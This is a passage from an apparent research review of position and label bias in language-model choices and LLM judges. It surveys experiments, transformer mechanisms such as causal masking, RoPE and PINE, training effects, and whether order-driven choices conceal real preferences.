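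The strongest evidence against a label effect in recent models comes from Huang and Zhang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). They asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly or acceptably. They then asked each model again in several formats, including a forced choice between two lettered verdicts. For the forced choice, they tested both orders of the verdicts with both assignments of letters. Which letter stood for which verdict had no effect, but the order of the verdicts affected some models.

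Most of the stories were easy for the models, which limits what this result can show. In 83% of the story-model pairs that Huang and Zhang checked for order effects, the model gave the same verdict in all 33 of its first answers. A large gap in value between the two options hides small biases of any kind, and the models could also see their earlier answer when they chose again. But the test detected order effects of more than 10 percentage points in GPT-5-mini, so it should also have detected a letter effect of similar size in that model.

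Zheng and colleagues tested much older models, many of them small and not trained to follow instructions. Newer models may be better at connecting a letter with the option it labels. That would explain why the letters mattered in 2023 but not in Huang and Zhang's experiment, though no study in this group ran old and new models on the same crossed prompts.

### From multiple-choice questions to pairs

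Zheng and colleagues also ran their test with only two options, the correct answer and one wrong one. Removing the letters again reduced the bias for most models; the exceptions were Llama-2-13B and two poorly trained Falcon models. Label bias therefore occurs even without a long list of options.

The preferred letter is less likely to carry over to pairwise choices or to other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored C and B in four-option questions, but that is weak evidence of how it would choose between A and B alone. Models from the same family did not share a preferred letter either, so a new model's preference has to be measured directly.

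Pairwise judging also differs from an exam question in ways that could make the slot more important. Exam options are usually a few words long, while a judge may compare two essays. The judge often writes out its reasoning before it names a letter, whereas the open models in the 2023 study answered immediately. A judge's prompt also often includes another long text, such as the article that two summaries are based on, and the placement of that text matters a great deal.

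### Moving the article

Zarei and colleagues collected 200 science articles published in the *Guardian* between July and October 2025 and had four models summarize each one. At first, longer summaries won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner. The researchers therefore limited each summary to about 10% of its article's length, which reduced the figure to 57%.

Four summaries make six pairs per article, or 1,200 pairs in total. Four judges compared every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. They did this once with the article before the two summaries and once with the article after them. The first summary was always "Summary A". The table gives the percentage of pairs on which a judge picked the same slot in both orders:

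| Judge | Article first: first slot twice | Article first: second slot twice | Summaries first: first slot twice | Summaries first: second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

The total reversal rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b with the summaries first to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first. Putting the article first reduced reversals for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini but increased them for DeepSeek-V3.1.

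In seven of the eight settings, the judge favored the slot next to the article, which is the first slot when the article comes before the summaries and the second when it comes after them. DeepSeek-V3.1 would appear to have an extreme primacy bias in a study that put the article first and a marked recency bias in a study that put it last. The labels cannot explain the switch, because "A" came first in both layouts.

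The same arithmetic that separates slot from label can separate the pull of the article from any bias that stays constant. Take the primacy rate minus the recency rate in each layout. Half the difference between the two results is the pull toward the article, and half their sum is a constant pull toward the first slot or toward "A", in percentage points:

| Judge | Pull toward the slot next to the article | Constant pull toward the first slot or "A" |
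|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +35 | +16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +9 | −16 |
| GPT-5-mini | +18 | −14 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | +7 | +6 |

All four judges, including GPT-4o-mini, favored the option nearer the article. GPT-4o-mini was the one exception to the overall pattern because its constant preference for the second slot or the letter "B" outweighed the article's effect when the article came first. Zarei and colleagues did not vary the labels independently of the order, so their experiment cannot show whether the slot or the letter caused that constant preference.

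The evidence is weaker for GPT-OSS-120b, which favored the slot next to the article by only one percentage point when the summaries came first. In a repeat test on 50 articles with the summaries first, about 15% of its verdicts changed between identical calls, compared with 1.6% for GPT-4o-mini. Subtracting these rates from each model's reversal rate leaves about 9 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120b and 44 for GPT-4o-mini.

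In both layouts, the favored slot is next to the article, but it is also nearer the middle of the prompt. The other summary is next to the opening or the final instructions. Any of these facts could explain the preference, and a third layout, such as one with an unrelated text in place of the article, could separate the explanations. The experiment covered one kind of article and one task, so it is unclear whether a short question placed before two chatbot answers has the same effect.

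### The wording of the question

The direction of the bias can also change when the layout stays the same. Huang and Zhang found this in GPT-5-mini, which showed most of the order effects in their study. When the model could reply freely and only had to end with one of two verdicts, it favored the verdict mentioned first in the instruction by 16 percentage points. But it favored the last-mentioned answer by 23 points in yes/no questions and by 13 points when it had to choose between lettered verdicts.

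An even smaller change reversed the direction of GPT-4o-mini's position bias. Zarei and colleagues repeated their comparisons with a prompt that also allowed the answer "Equal". With the summaries first, GPT-4o-mini used this option in only 0.5% of its answers, yet its first-slot share rose from 37% to 60%. Its reversal rate hardly changed (46% before, 42% after), so a study that reported only reversals would have missed this change. The new wording changed 24% of the verdicts that named a winner both times, while repeating an identical prompt changed fewer than 3%, so random variation is not a plausible explanation.

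The subject of the question may also matter. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats several political science studies with language models, reports that one model reversed its choice on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. The model slightly favored the second statement in the first study and showed almost no preference for either position in the other. Its documented tendency to favor the first option did not explain either result.

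A label's own meaning can also bias the choice. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, turned neutral A/B questions in English into yes/no questions. The number of answers equivalent to B rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The models tended to say "no" whether that meant agreement or disagreement, so the bias was toward the word itself. Huang and Zhang found a much smaller imbalance between "yes" and "no" in newer models, at most 7 percentage points on the moral questions when nobody challenged the model's answer.

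Worked examples in the prompt can also change which letter a model favors. Llama-30B avoided the letter C when Zheng and colleagues gave it a question on its own, but favored C when five solved questions came first.

### What a study needs to vary

Every pair should appear in both orders. If the aim is only to estimate the value gap, the labels can stay in their usual places, because swapping the options reverses the sign of both the slot effect and the label effect. To identify what causes the bias, a study also has to vary the labels independently of the slots.

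Separating slot effects from label effects doesn't require extra calls. Researchers can label the first option "A" for a random half of the pairs and "B" for the other half, and still show each pair only twice. This gives estimates of the average slot and label effects, but not of the effects for any single pair. Researchers can also give the options random identifiers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a design that uses random identifiers, both orders and several rewordings of each question.

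Swapping the options doesn't change the prompt's layout or wording, so researchers need to vary these separately. If the prompt contains a shared text, it should come before the options in some prompts and after them in others. The wording should also vary, including the form of the answer and whether the model may call a tie. Two orders, two label assignments, two layouts and two wordings make 16 prompts per pair. If that is too many, researchers can assign layouts and wordings to pairs at random, as long as both orders of a pair use the same ones. Otherwise, the model's choice might change because of the layout or wording rather than the order.

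A study that uses a single prompt can report how often its judge reverses its choice under that prompt, but it should not claim that the judge has a general primacy or recency bias. A correction estimated for that prompt may also shift choices in the wrong direction under another.

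## How the model's internal processing produces the bias

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in one direction. They therefore process the first and second options differently, even when the content is identical. Researchers have traced parts of this process in small models and proved some results about how it affects the influence of early and late text.

### From the prompt to a letter

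A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates the vectors in a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two main steps. The first, attention, updates the vector at each position using a weighted average of information from other positions, with closer matches given more weight. The second, a small network called an MLP, processes each position's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, which is called a residual connection. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for each possible next token, including "A" and "B".

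Causal masking lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If X comes first, the model computes X's vectors without information about Y, while Y's vectors can include information about X. Swapping the order reverses this. Only tokens after both options, such as the final instructions, can draw directly on both.

Position encoding makes attention depend on where the tokens are. The most common kind, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that grows with position. How well two tokens match then depends on both their content and the distance between them.

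Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that only the causal mask and the position encoding in a transformer treat positions differently. Position bias must therefore pass through one or both of them. That isn't enough to predict which slot a model will favor, or how strongly.

### Choosing an option, then its letter

In January 2026, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt proposed in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that models answer multiple-choice questions in two stages. They first select an option by its content, and later bind it to a symbol, such as the letter "B". The evidence comes from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which answered four-option questions that either tested easy science or asked for a color named in the prompt.

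Wong and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's vectors. A probe could identify the winning option at the line break after the last option, before the model reached the words "Answer: (". When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the options in place, the same probe could still identify the winner's position but not its letter. The letter became readable only near the answer, in later layers.

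A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Wong and colleagues therefore also tried activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one run into another and measures how much the answer shifts toward the first run's. A result of 0 means the patch has no effect, and 1 means it fully restores the original answer's score.

One experiment edited a "this option is correct" signal at the end of individual options, in effect marking a wrong option as correct. The answer moved toward the marked option's letter, with scores of 0.75 to 0.87 in Llama and 0.38 to 0.45 in Qwen. The model's evaluation of each option therefore affects its answer.

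Another experiment edited the signal that identifies the overall winner. Editing it at the last token before the answer strongly affected the answer, but editing it at the line break after the last option had almost no effect, even though the signal can already be read there. The interventions support the start and end of the two-stage account better than the step in between.

A slot preference could enter during the first stage. The model has no other option to compare with when it reads the first one, and in both models the first option's vectors looked different from the others. Vectors at later options also carried information about whether the preceding option was correct. A judge that reads the first option on its own but the second in the context of the first could end up favoring either slot.

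A label preference could arise in the second stage if the model gives "A" a higher score than "B" before the content has any effect.

The two kinds of bias may overlap. Relabeling the options changed how Qwen3-8B represented their positions, which suggests that it mixes list order with alphabetical order. Llama relied more on list order alone. Wong and colleagues did not measure position bias, so the idea that it arises in either stage is still a hypothesis. If it is right, a slot bias should already appear in the winner signal after the last option, and a pure label bias should appear only near the answer.

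### Interventions in pairwise judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, intervened on 41 open models as they compared two answers. Replacing a model's internal vectors first changed the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the layers, but the verdict became directly readable only at about 91%. These findings are consistent with the choice forming well before the model expresses it as a letter. The 58% figure is approximate because the researchers tested only ten depths.

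Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Switching off the heads most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others. This is the most direct evidence that attention contributes to position bias in judges.

However, between 46% and 67% of the bias remained. Mukherjee and Sitaram traced the indirect effects behind biased verdicts and found that more of them passed through MLPs than through attention. An MLP cannot compare positions by itself, but it can transform the information that attention has brought to a position. Position information may therefore enter through attention but have much of its effect outside it.

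*Will the Judge Flip?* trained probes on the judge's internal vectors just before its verdict in one order, to predict whether it would reverse its choice in the other. Given one pair that the judge reversed and one that it did not, the probes rated the reversed pair as more likely to reverse 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. They did better than a predictor based on the gap between the letter scores, the judge's stated confidence, the lengths of the answers and the initial choice. A narrow margin between "A" and "B" therefore does not fully explain sensitivity to order, at least in these four small judges, but the probes do not show what causes it.

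### How influence builds up across layers

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analyzed what causal masking does when many layers of attention follow one another. A tiny example shows the effect. Suppose a prompt has four tokens: an opening instruction, X, Y and the final position, where the answer will appear. Suppose also that attention always spreads evenly over the current position and all earlier ones. The final position then draws its information from the four tokens in these shares:

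| Layers | Opening | X | Y | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

After one layer, X and Y influence the final position equally. In the second layer, the final position draws on a version of Y that contains information from X, while X contains nothing from Y. By the third layer, X has three times the influence of Y, but the opening has far more than either.

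Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as the number of layers t grows, even when attention is uneven, as long as the network's weights stay within certain bounds. The share of the token at position j shrinks at least as fast as (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ, where ε is a small positive constant, so later tokens lose influence faster.

Position encodings can pull the other way. In one simple type, attention scores fall by a fixed amount m for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues show that influence then peaks at a distance of about

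t / (eᵐ − 1)

tokens before the current position. With 30 layers and m = 0.1, the peak is about 285 tokens back. If the answer comes right after two 200-token texts, the peak falls in the first one. If the texts have 600 tokens each, it falls in the second. RoPE produces a similar but weaker effect under the assumptions of the proof.

The theory predicts that adding layers shifts influence toward early text and that a stronger distance penalty shifts it toward recent text, so it does not imply that every model favors the first slot. Wu and colleagues confirmed both predictions in small attention-only networks, using training data in which the correct item was equally likely to be in any position.

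The analysis left out residual connections, and the collapse onto the first token that it predicted does not happen in real models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds residual connections, which help recent tokens keep their influence. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, this reduced the average mismatch between predicted and measured influence from 0.62 to 0.09. The resulting influence curves were often U-shaped, higher at both ends of the prompt than in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports the same U-shape in untrained networks, with or without RoPE, so a model does not have to learn it.

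Even if the first text has more influence on the answer, the model may not prefer it, because its flaws may count for more as well as its strengths. The U-shape also does not predict the results of Zarei and colleagues, whose judges mostly favored the summary nearer the middle of the prompt.

### PINE as a test of the attention account

If the causal mask and the position encoding make the model's computation depend on the order of the options, changing both should remove the effect of order. Wang and colleagues changed both with a method called PINE (position-invariant inference), which works on an existing model without further training.

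PINE lets each option attend to the other but keeps the causal mask within each option, because the order of its words still matters. It also replaces the options' positions in the prompt. While the model processes one option, PINE positions that option after the other. For tokens that follow both options, it computes each option's attention score without position encoding and assigns the higher-scoring option the nearer position. It averages this score over the option's length, because summing made models favor longer texts.

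Wang and colleagues prove that with PINE, exchanging the options leaves the output unchanged. Without it, order affected up to 48% of the pairs for some models. PINE's design guarantees the drop to zero, so the experiment really tests whether the judge still works. The proof covers only the order of the options, so if an option keeps the letter "A" when it moves, a preference for that letter can remain.

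They tested PINE on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer. The table shows accuracy on its reasoning questions, in percent. The average of the two orders is added here for comparison:

| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average | Random order, as reported | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
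| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 43.3 | 57.2 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Wang and colleagues report that PINE gains 8 to 10 points over random order in most cases. But a random mix of the two orders should score close to their average, and for four of the nine judges it scored below both, for unclear reasons. Compared with the average of the two orders, PINE's mean gain is 3.6 points rather than 7.1, and Qwen1.5 72B loses about 7 points. On the full benchmark, the gains over random order were smaller, between 0.6 and 5.1 points, and Qwen1.5 72B again did worse with PINE.

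PINE removes order sensitivity and usually keeps or improves accuracy. This supports the view that order information enters the model through the attention mask and the position encoding, but it doesn't show which of the two produces a given model's bias.

Wang and colleagues blocked attention between the two options but left the position encoding, RoPE, unchanged. On the reasoning questions, Llama 3 8B had been 14 points more accurate when the better answer came first. With attention blocked, it was 23 points more accurate when the better answer came second. We would expect this reversal if causal attention favors early text and RoPE favors recent text. But in Qwen1.5 7B, the same change increased the advantage of the first position from 8 points to 17. The relative strength of the two effects evidently differs between models, or something else is involved.

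PINE took about twice as long as normal judging, roughly as long as it takes to ask about each pair in both orders. It also requires access to the model's internal computation, so users of closed models cannot apply it.

### What training contributes

Architecture alone does not explain why judges with the same kind of causal mask differ as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did in Zhang and colleagues' data. A fixed preference for one position also cannot explain a bias whose direction changes with the quality of the options. Sources other than attention are possible too, since *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports a U-shaped recall curve in Falcon Mamba 7B, which reads text in order without attention.

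Training data probably explains part of the bias. When Wu and colleagues trained small networks on data where the relevant item was always first or last, networks with position encodings learned to favor both ends. A network with only a causal mask learned to favor the beginning but not the end. Training can therefore shape the bias, but the architecture limits how.

A little fine-tuning can correct some preferences for a particular option. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of bar-exam questions, Llama 2 chose option C too often, and fine-tuning on about 75 to 125 examples brought its choices close to balance. This result doesn't show where the preference came from.

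Preference tuning might also create or strengthen position bias. It often relies on a reward model, which scores answers so that the language model can learn to produce better ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports position bias in strong reward models and warns that tuning could pass it on. Models trained as judges can also be very sensitive to order. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the accuracy of one judge, RRM-7B, fell from 75.8% to 29.6% when the order changed. The researchers' own judge, trained with the answers in random order, stayed stable. The two judges differed in other ways too, so randomization may not fully explain the gap.

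In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo-3-7B for arbitrary open-ended choices, such as a random number, after every stage of training. They looked for favorite answers that disappeared when the question was reworded, and found them on 8% of questions after pretraining, 25% after supervised fine-tuning and 39% after preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The questions had no slots or labels, so this is only an analogy for position bias. Because all four versions of Olmo are public, researchers could test each one by swapping the order of the options to see when position bias appears.

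### From small models to the preferences of frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from open models and from questions with a right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on MMLU exam questions in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moving the correct answer through all four slots. When the models answered immediately, accuracy differed between the best and worst slots by 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B but only 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this gap for most models, and Li and colleagues describe models with extended reasoning as nearly immune.

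This does not show that the order effect (b) is small in those models, because when a model knows the answer, the value gap (d) is large and can outweigh b. Large judge models still often change their choice when the order of two closely matched summaries is swapped.

Reasoning can also have the opposite effect when there is no right answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated position bias in the economic choices of four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, with and without written reasoning:

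| Model | Position bias without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.31 | −1.14 |

With reasoning, the bias grew in three models and changed direction in the fourth. Reasoning also made the choices more deterministic in general, which may account for part of the increase. A slight lean toward one slot may also affect the first sentences of the reasoning, which the rest then builds on. If so, the bias enters while the model is writing its reasoning, and the last step from option to letter contributes little to it.

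The two-stage account may therefore describe one-letter answers better than answers reached through reasoning. It is also unclear what would replace the "correct" signal when a model chooses between money and a car. Researchers could look for such a signal in open models by repeating the patching experiments on two-option preference questions, using both orders and both label assignments. Outside researchers can observe only the answers of closed frontier models, so they have to infer the mechanism from how those answers change with the prompt.

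## Whether an order-driven choice conceals a preference

A model that picks a different option after an order swap may be indifferent and use the slot to break the tie, in which case the value gap d, in the notation above, is zero. Or it may favor one option too weakly to overcome the order effect b, in which case d is smaller than b but not zero.

A judge that breaks a true tie by position loses nothing, but a judge with a hidden preference picks the option it considers worse in one of the two orders. The distinction also affects how we describe a model's taste. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) covers data on how often models choose model-written text. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions that it had written itself, order decided 72% of the cases. Model-written text won 83% of the comparisons that Llama decided the same way in both orders, but only 63% of all comparisons.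 The 63% figure is the better summary of Llama's taste if the order-driven choices are ties, while 83% is closer if they hide the same preference as its other choices.

At temperature 0, even a complete set of answers may not show whether an order-driven choice conceals a preference. Suppose one model treats any log-odds gap smaller than 2 between the options as a tie and then picks the first slot. Another compares the options in every pair but adds 2 to the log-odds of the first slot. Both models give the same answer to every prompt, because each picks the first slot when the gap is smaller than 2 and the preferred option when it is larger. We could distinguish them using answers sampled at a nonzero temperature, other comparisons that involve the same options, or a different set of permitted answers.

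### The case for indifference

Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects are a strategy models have learned for expressing indifference. Their prompt allows only "A" or "B", so a model with no preference cannot indicate this directly. It might always answer "A" as a placeholder, as a person might on a survey.

In a random sample of five pairs per model, drawn from pairs where the model had no strong lean toward either option, GPT-4o often favored "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often favored "B". A placeholder would produce this pattern, but so would a constant b, whose effect is easiest to see where d is small.

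Their main evidence comes from predicting choices. They gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. They fitted the means and variances to some of a model's choices and predicted the rest. For a wide range of models, the predictions were markedly more accurate when the researchers pooled both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split. They call this strong evidence that order effects signal neutrality.

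A hidden preference would produce the same improvement. Suppose the model's preference for X is d = 0.5 and the order effect is b = 2, both in log-odds. The model then picks X 92% of the time when X is first and 18% of the time when X is second. Data from only one order would make either X or Y look like a strong favorite, while pooling both orders gives X a 55% share. The pooled share fits the model's other choices better because it is closer to the real, nonzero gap between X and Y. Any method that removes b should improve the predictions, whatever causes b.

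The accuracy score also cannot settle the question, because Mazeika and colleagues reduce each held-out pair to a winner before comparing it with the prediction. The score therefore does not show whether a 50% or a 55% share describes a pair better.

A sharper test would fit the utilities without the pairs on which the model's choice reverses when the options are swapped, then use them to predict which option the model should slightly favor in each of those pairs. The model's sampled answers on those pairs should tend to match the predictions if it has hidden preferences, and should be unrelated to them if it is indifferent.

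### The car and the money

Mazeika and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with GPT-4o's choices between the car and the money. GPT-4o chooses the car over $1,000, chooses $10,000 over the car, and answers "A" in both orders when the amount is $3,000. They conclude that its preferences are meaningful and that it answers "A" when it has no strong opinion about the trade-off.

If more money is always better, however, GPT-4o can be strictly indifferent at only one amount. If $3,000 is worth exactly as much as the car, $3,001 is worth more. A round number is unlikely to be that exact amount, so GPT-4o probably also answers "A" in both orders at $2,900 and $3,100. The width of the range over which it does so would measure b.

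Here is how the calculation would work. For quantities such as years of healthy life, Mazeika and colleagues found that utility often grows with the logarithm of the amount. Assume that this holds for money too, and let V be the sum that GPT-4o values as much as the car. The value gap for a sum M is then d = a ln(M/V), where a is the model's sensitivity to money. GPT-4o should favor the same slot in both orders whenever M lies between

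V·e^(−b/a) and V·e^(b/a)

The three published amounts place the lower end of this range between $1,000 and $3,000 and the upper end between $3,000 and $10,000, so the upper end is less than ten times the lower. The pull toward "A" is therefore equivalent to changing the amount of money by a factor of less than √10, or about 3.2. V, the car's value, is the geometric mean of the two ends, so it lies between about $1,700 and $5,500. Testing more amounts would narrow both estimates.

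A range of reversals would not by itself prove that the slot overrides a preference. GPT-4o might have what Mazeika and colleagues call a preferential gap, which means that it has no settled ranking of the two options at all. An extra $100 would not create a preference in that case either. Sampled answers could tell the difference. The table below uses invented values (V = $3,000, a = 6 and b = 5) to show what a hidden preference would look like:

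| Sum offered | Money chosen when first | Money chosen when second |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 17% | 0% |
| $2,000 | 93% | 0% |
| $3,000 | 99% | 1% |
| $4,500 | 100% | 7% |
| $10,000 | 100% | 90% |

Between $2,000 and $4,500, the model nearly always picks the first slot. In the rare exceptions, it nearly always chooses the car at $2,000 and the money at $4,500. If it had a preferential gap, the exceptions would be split about equally between the car and the money throughout the range.

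### Putting a price on the slot

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) used a ladder of prices like this one to study AI shopping assistants. They showed models two products with matching ratings and specifications, added a marketing claim to one, and raised its price in steps of up to 26%. The claim's value to a model is the price increase at which the model picks that product half the time. They alternated the order of the products and sampled each price 24 times per pair at temperature 0.7.

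The same method expresses the effect of the first slot as a percentage of the product's price. The effect was equivalent to at most 3.2% for the models that responded to price, 14.0% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for two others. Buecheler and colleagues warn that a strong preference for the first option averages out to a 50% share, which looks like indifference. A shopping assistant that pays 14% more for a comparable product because it came first is hardly indifferent in the ordinary sense, unless it treats a higher price as a sign of quality. A high figure can also mean that the model gives little weight to price, because the method divides b by price sensitivity.

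Researchers could measure position bias this way in any preference study. They could treat "ten people are saved, listed as option A" and "ten people are saved, listed as option B" as separate outcomes, estimate a utility for each, and express the difference in dollars or lives. If the bias favors A on some questions and B on others, they could compare the favored slot on each question with the other slot, instead of A with B.

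If the model chooses by position only when it is indifferent between the options, the result is misleading. A person who ticks A whenever two answers seem equally good does not value the letter A, and would not give up a life or a dollar to choose it. This is a good objection to calling the number a value that the model holds, but the number would still be useful as a measure of how large a real difference between the options their order can hide.

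Some studies already estimate how much position affects a choice, as Cai and colleagues do for models that judge texts. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) does something similar for pages of several products, with one coefficient for each position and another for the logarithm of price. The coefficients imply that, all else equal, a product in the first position could cost about 2.2 times as much as one in the baseline position and be equally likely to be chosen by one model, and about 1.6 times as much for another. With a prompt to ignore position and prioritize price, these factors fell to 1.2 and about 1.0.

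These fits assume that position adds to an option's appeal on every choice, so they don't test whether it does. A model that used position only to break near-ties would also get a positive coefficient for position.

### Letting the model answer "equal"

If models answer "A" to mean "equal", they should answer "equal" when the prompt allows it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added "equal" and "depends" to the options for 24 models. When asked about their preferences, the models gave one of these two answers 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Forced choices therefore hide many neutral answers. But "depends" is not the same as indifference, since a model may strongly favor each option under different circumstances.

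Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in different countries unequally. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) retested those countries using rating scales. The model again ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, but its scores were more uniform on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. This fits the view that forced choices turn weak or absent preferences into apparent rankings, although changing a rating scale is a different test from swapping the order of the options.

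GPT-4o-mini's behavior as a judge of summaries fits poorly with the view that order-driven choices reflect indifference. When Zarei and colleagues allowed the answer "Equal", the model almost never used it, and its reversal rate hardly changed. A model that picked a slot only because it couldn't declare a tie should have stopped doing so once it could. GPT-4o-mini may avoid the word "Equal" for some other reason, or it may behave differently when asked about its own preferences.

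### Résumés and paint colors

*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) is the most direct test of whether reversals hide preferences. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B were asked to choose the stronger of two job candidates or the better color for a child's room. GPT-4o-mini wrote the résumés, which covered four professions and four tiers of quality. Each model suggested its own colors, also in four tiers, and considered the colors within a tier comparable. GPT-4o-mini's best tier included Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue, and its worst included Onyx and Obsidian.

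The researchers checked that models favored items from each tier over items from the tier below. Within each tier, they picked a pair in which the model did not consistently favor either option. The models answered with the name of the color or the candidate. The colors were not labeled with letters or numbers, so a preference for "A" cannot explain the color results.

The table shows how often each model picked the first slot at temperature 1. Each color result comes from 100 calls and each résumé result from 192. The researchers added Claude 4 Sonnet later and tested it only on colors.

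| Model | Task | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Colors | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Colors | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | Colors | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Colors | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

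Every model favored the first slot in the best tier and the second slot in the worst, although the models switched at different points. Because the favored slot depends on how good the options are, a fixed tie-breaking rule such as "always pick the first" can't produce this pattern, though a more complicated one could.

Yin and colleagues suggest that models compare options with an implicit standard and exaggerate the difference. One simple version of this idea gives more weight to the first option. Let q be an option's quality relative to the standard, with weights w₁ for the first slot and w₂ for the second, and let the log-odds of choosing the first option be w₁q₁ − w₂q₂. For options X and Y,

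- d = (w₁ + w₂)(q_X − q_Y)/2
- b = (w₁ − w₂)(q_X + q_Y)/2

The value gap depends on the difference in quality, and the order effect depends on the average quality. If w₁ is larger than w₂, b is positive for two good options and negative for two poor ones. This would explain the choices between two options but not those among three, where models sometimes favored the middle one. At temperature 0, for example, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle color in the third tier. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain this.

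The résumé comparisons also show a preference for women that position bias mostly hid. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman, but it chose the candidate in its favored slot in 92.8% of them. When both candidates were the same gender, it chose the candidate in that slot 93.6% of the time. The difference was larger for Llama 3 8B, which chose its favored slot in 89.2% of same-gender comparisons and 72.3% of comparisons between a man and a woman. Across the three models, nearly all the candidates who won from the less favored slot were women.

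### Robust and fragile preferences

Yin and colleagues compare a model's choices at temperature 0 with its choices at temperature 1. They show the model both orders equally often and count how often it picks each option overall:

| Preference for X over Y | X's share at temperature 0 | X's share at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | about 100% | above 50% |
| Fragile | about 50% | above 50% |
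| None (indifferent) | about 50% | 50% |

A 50% share at temperature 0 means the model always picks the same position. A fragile preference is a real preference that order can override, and it becomes visible only when the model's answers vary.

A model that always chooses the first option can still have a preference between the two. For example, a model might assign a utility of 5 to option a and 5.1 to option b, with a bonus of 0.2 for whichever option comes first. At temperature 0, it chooses a when a is first (5.2 against 5.1) and b when b is first (5.3 against 5). The model looks indifferent, although it assigns b a higher utility.

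Now suppose temperature 1 adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's utility. When a is first, it wins unless the random amount is below −0.1, so it wins 62.5% of the time. When b is first, it wins unless the amount is below −0.3, so it wins 87.5% of the time. Over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the calls, which makes the preference for b visible.

Raising the temperature lets researchers see a difference in scores that greedy decoding hides, but it does not make the model compare the options more carefully. Token probabilities also show this difference when the provider discloses them.

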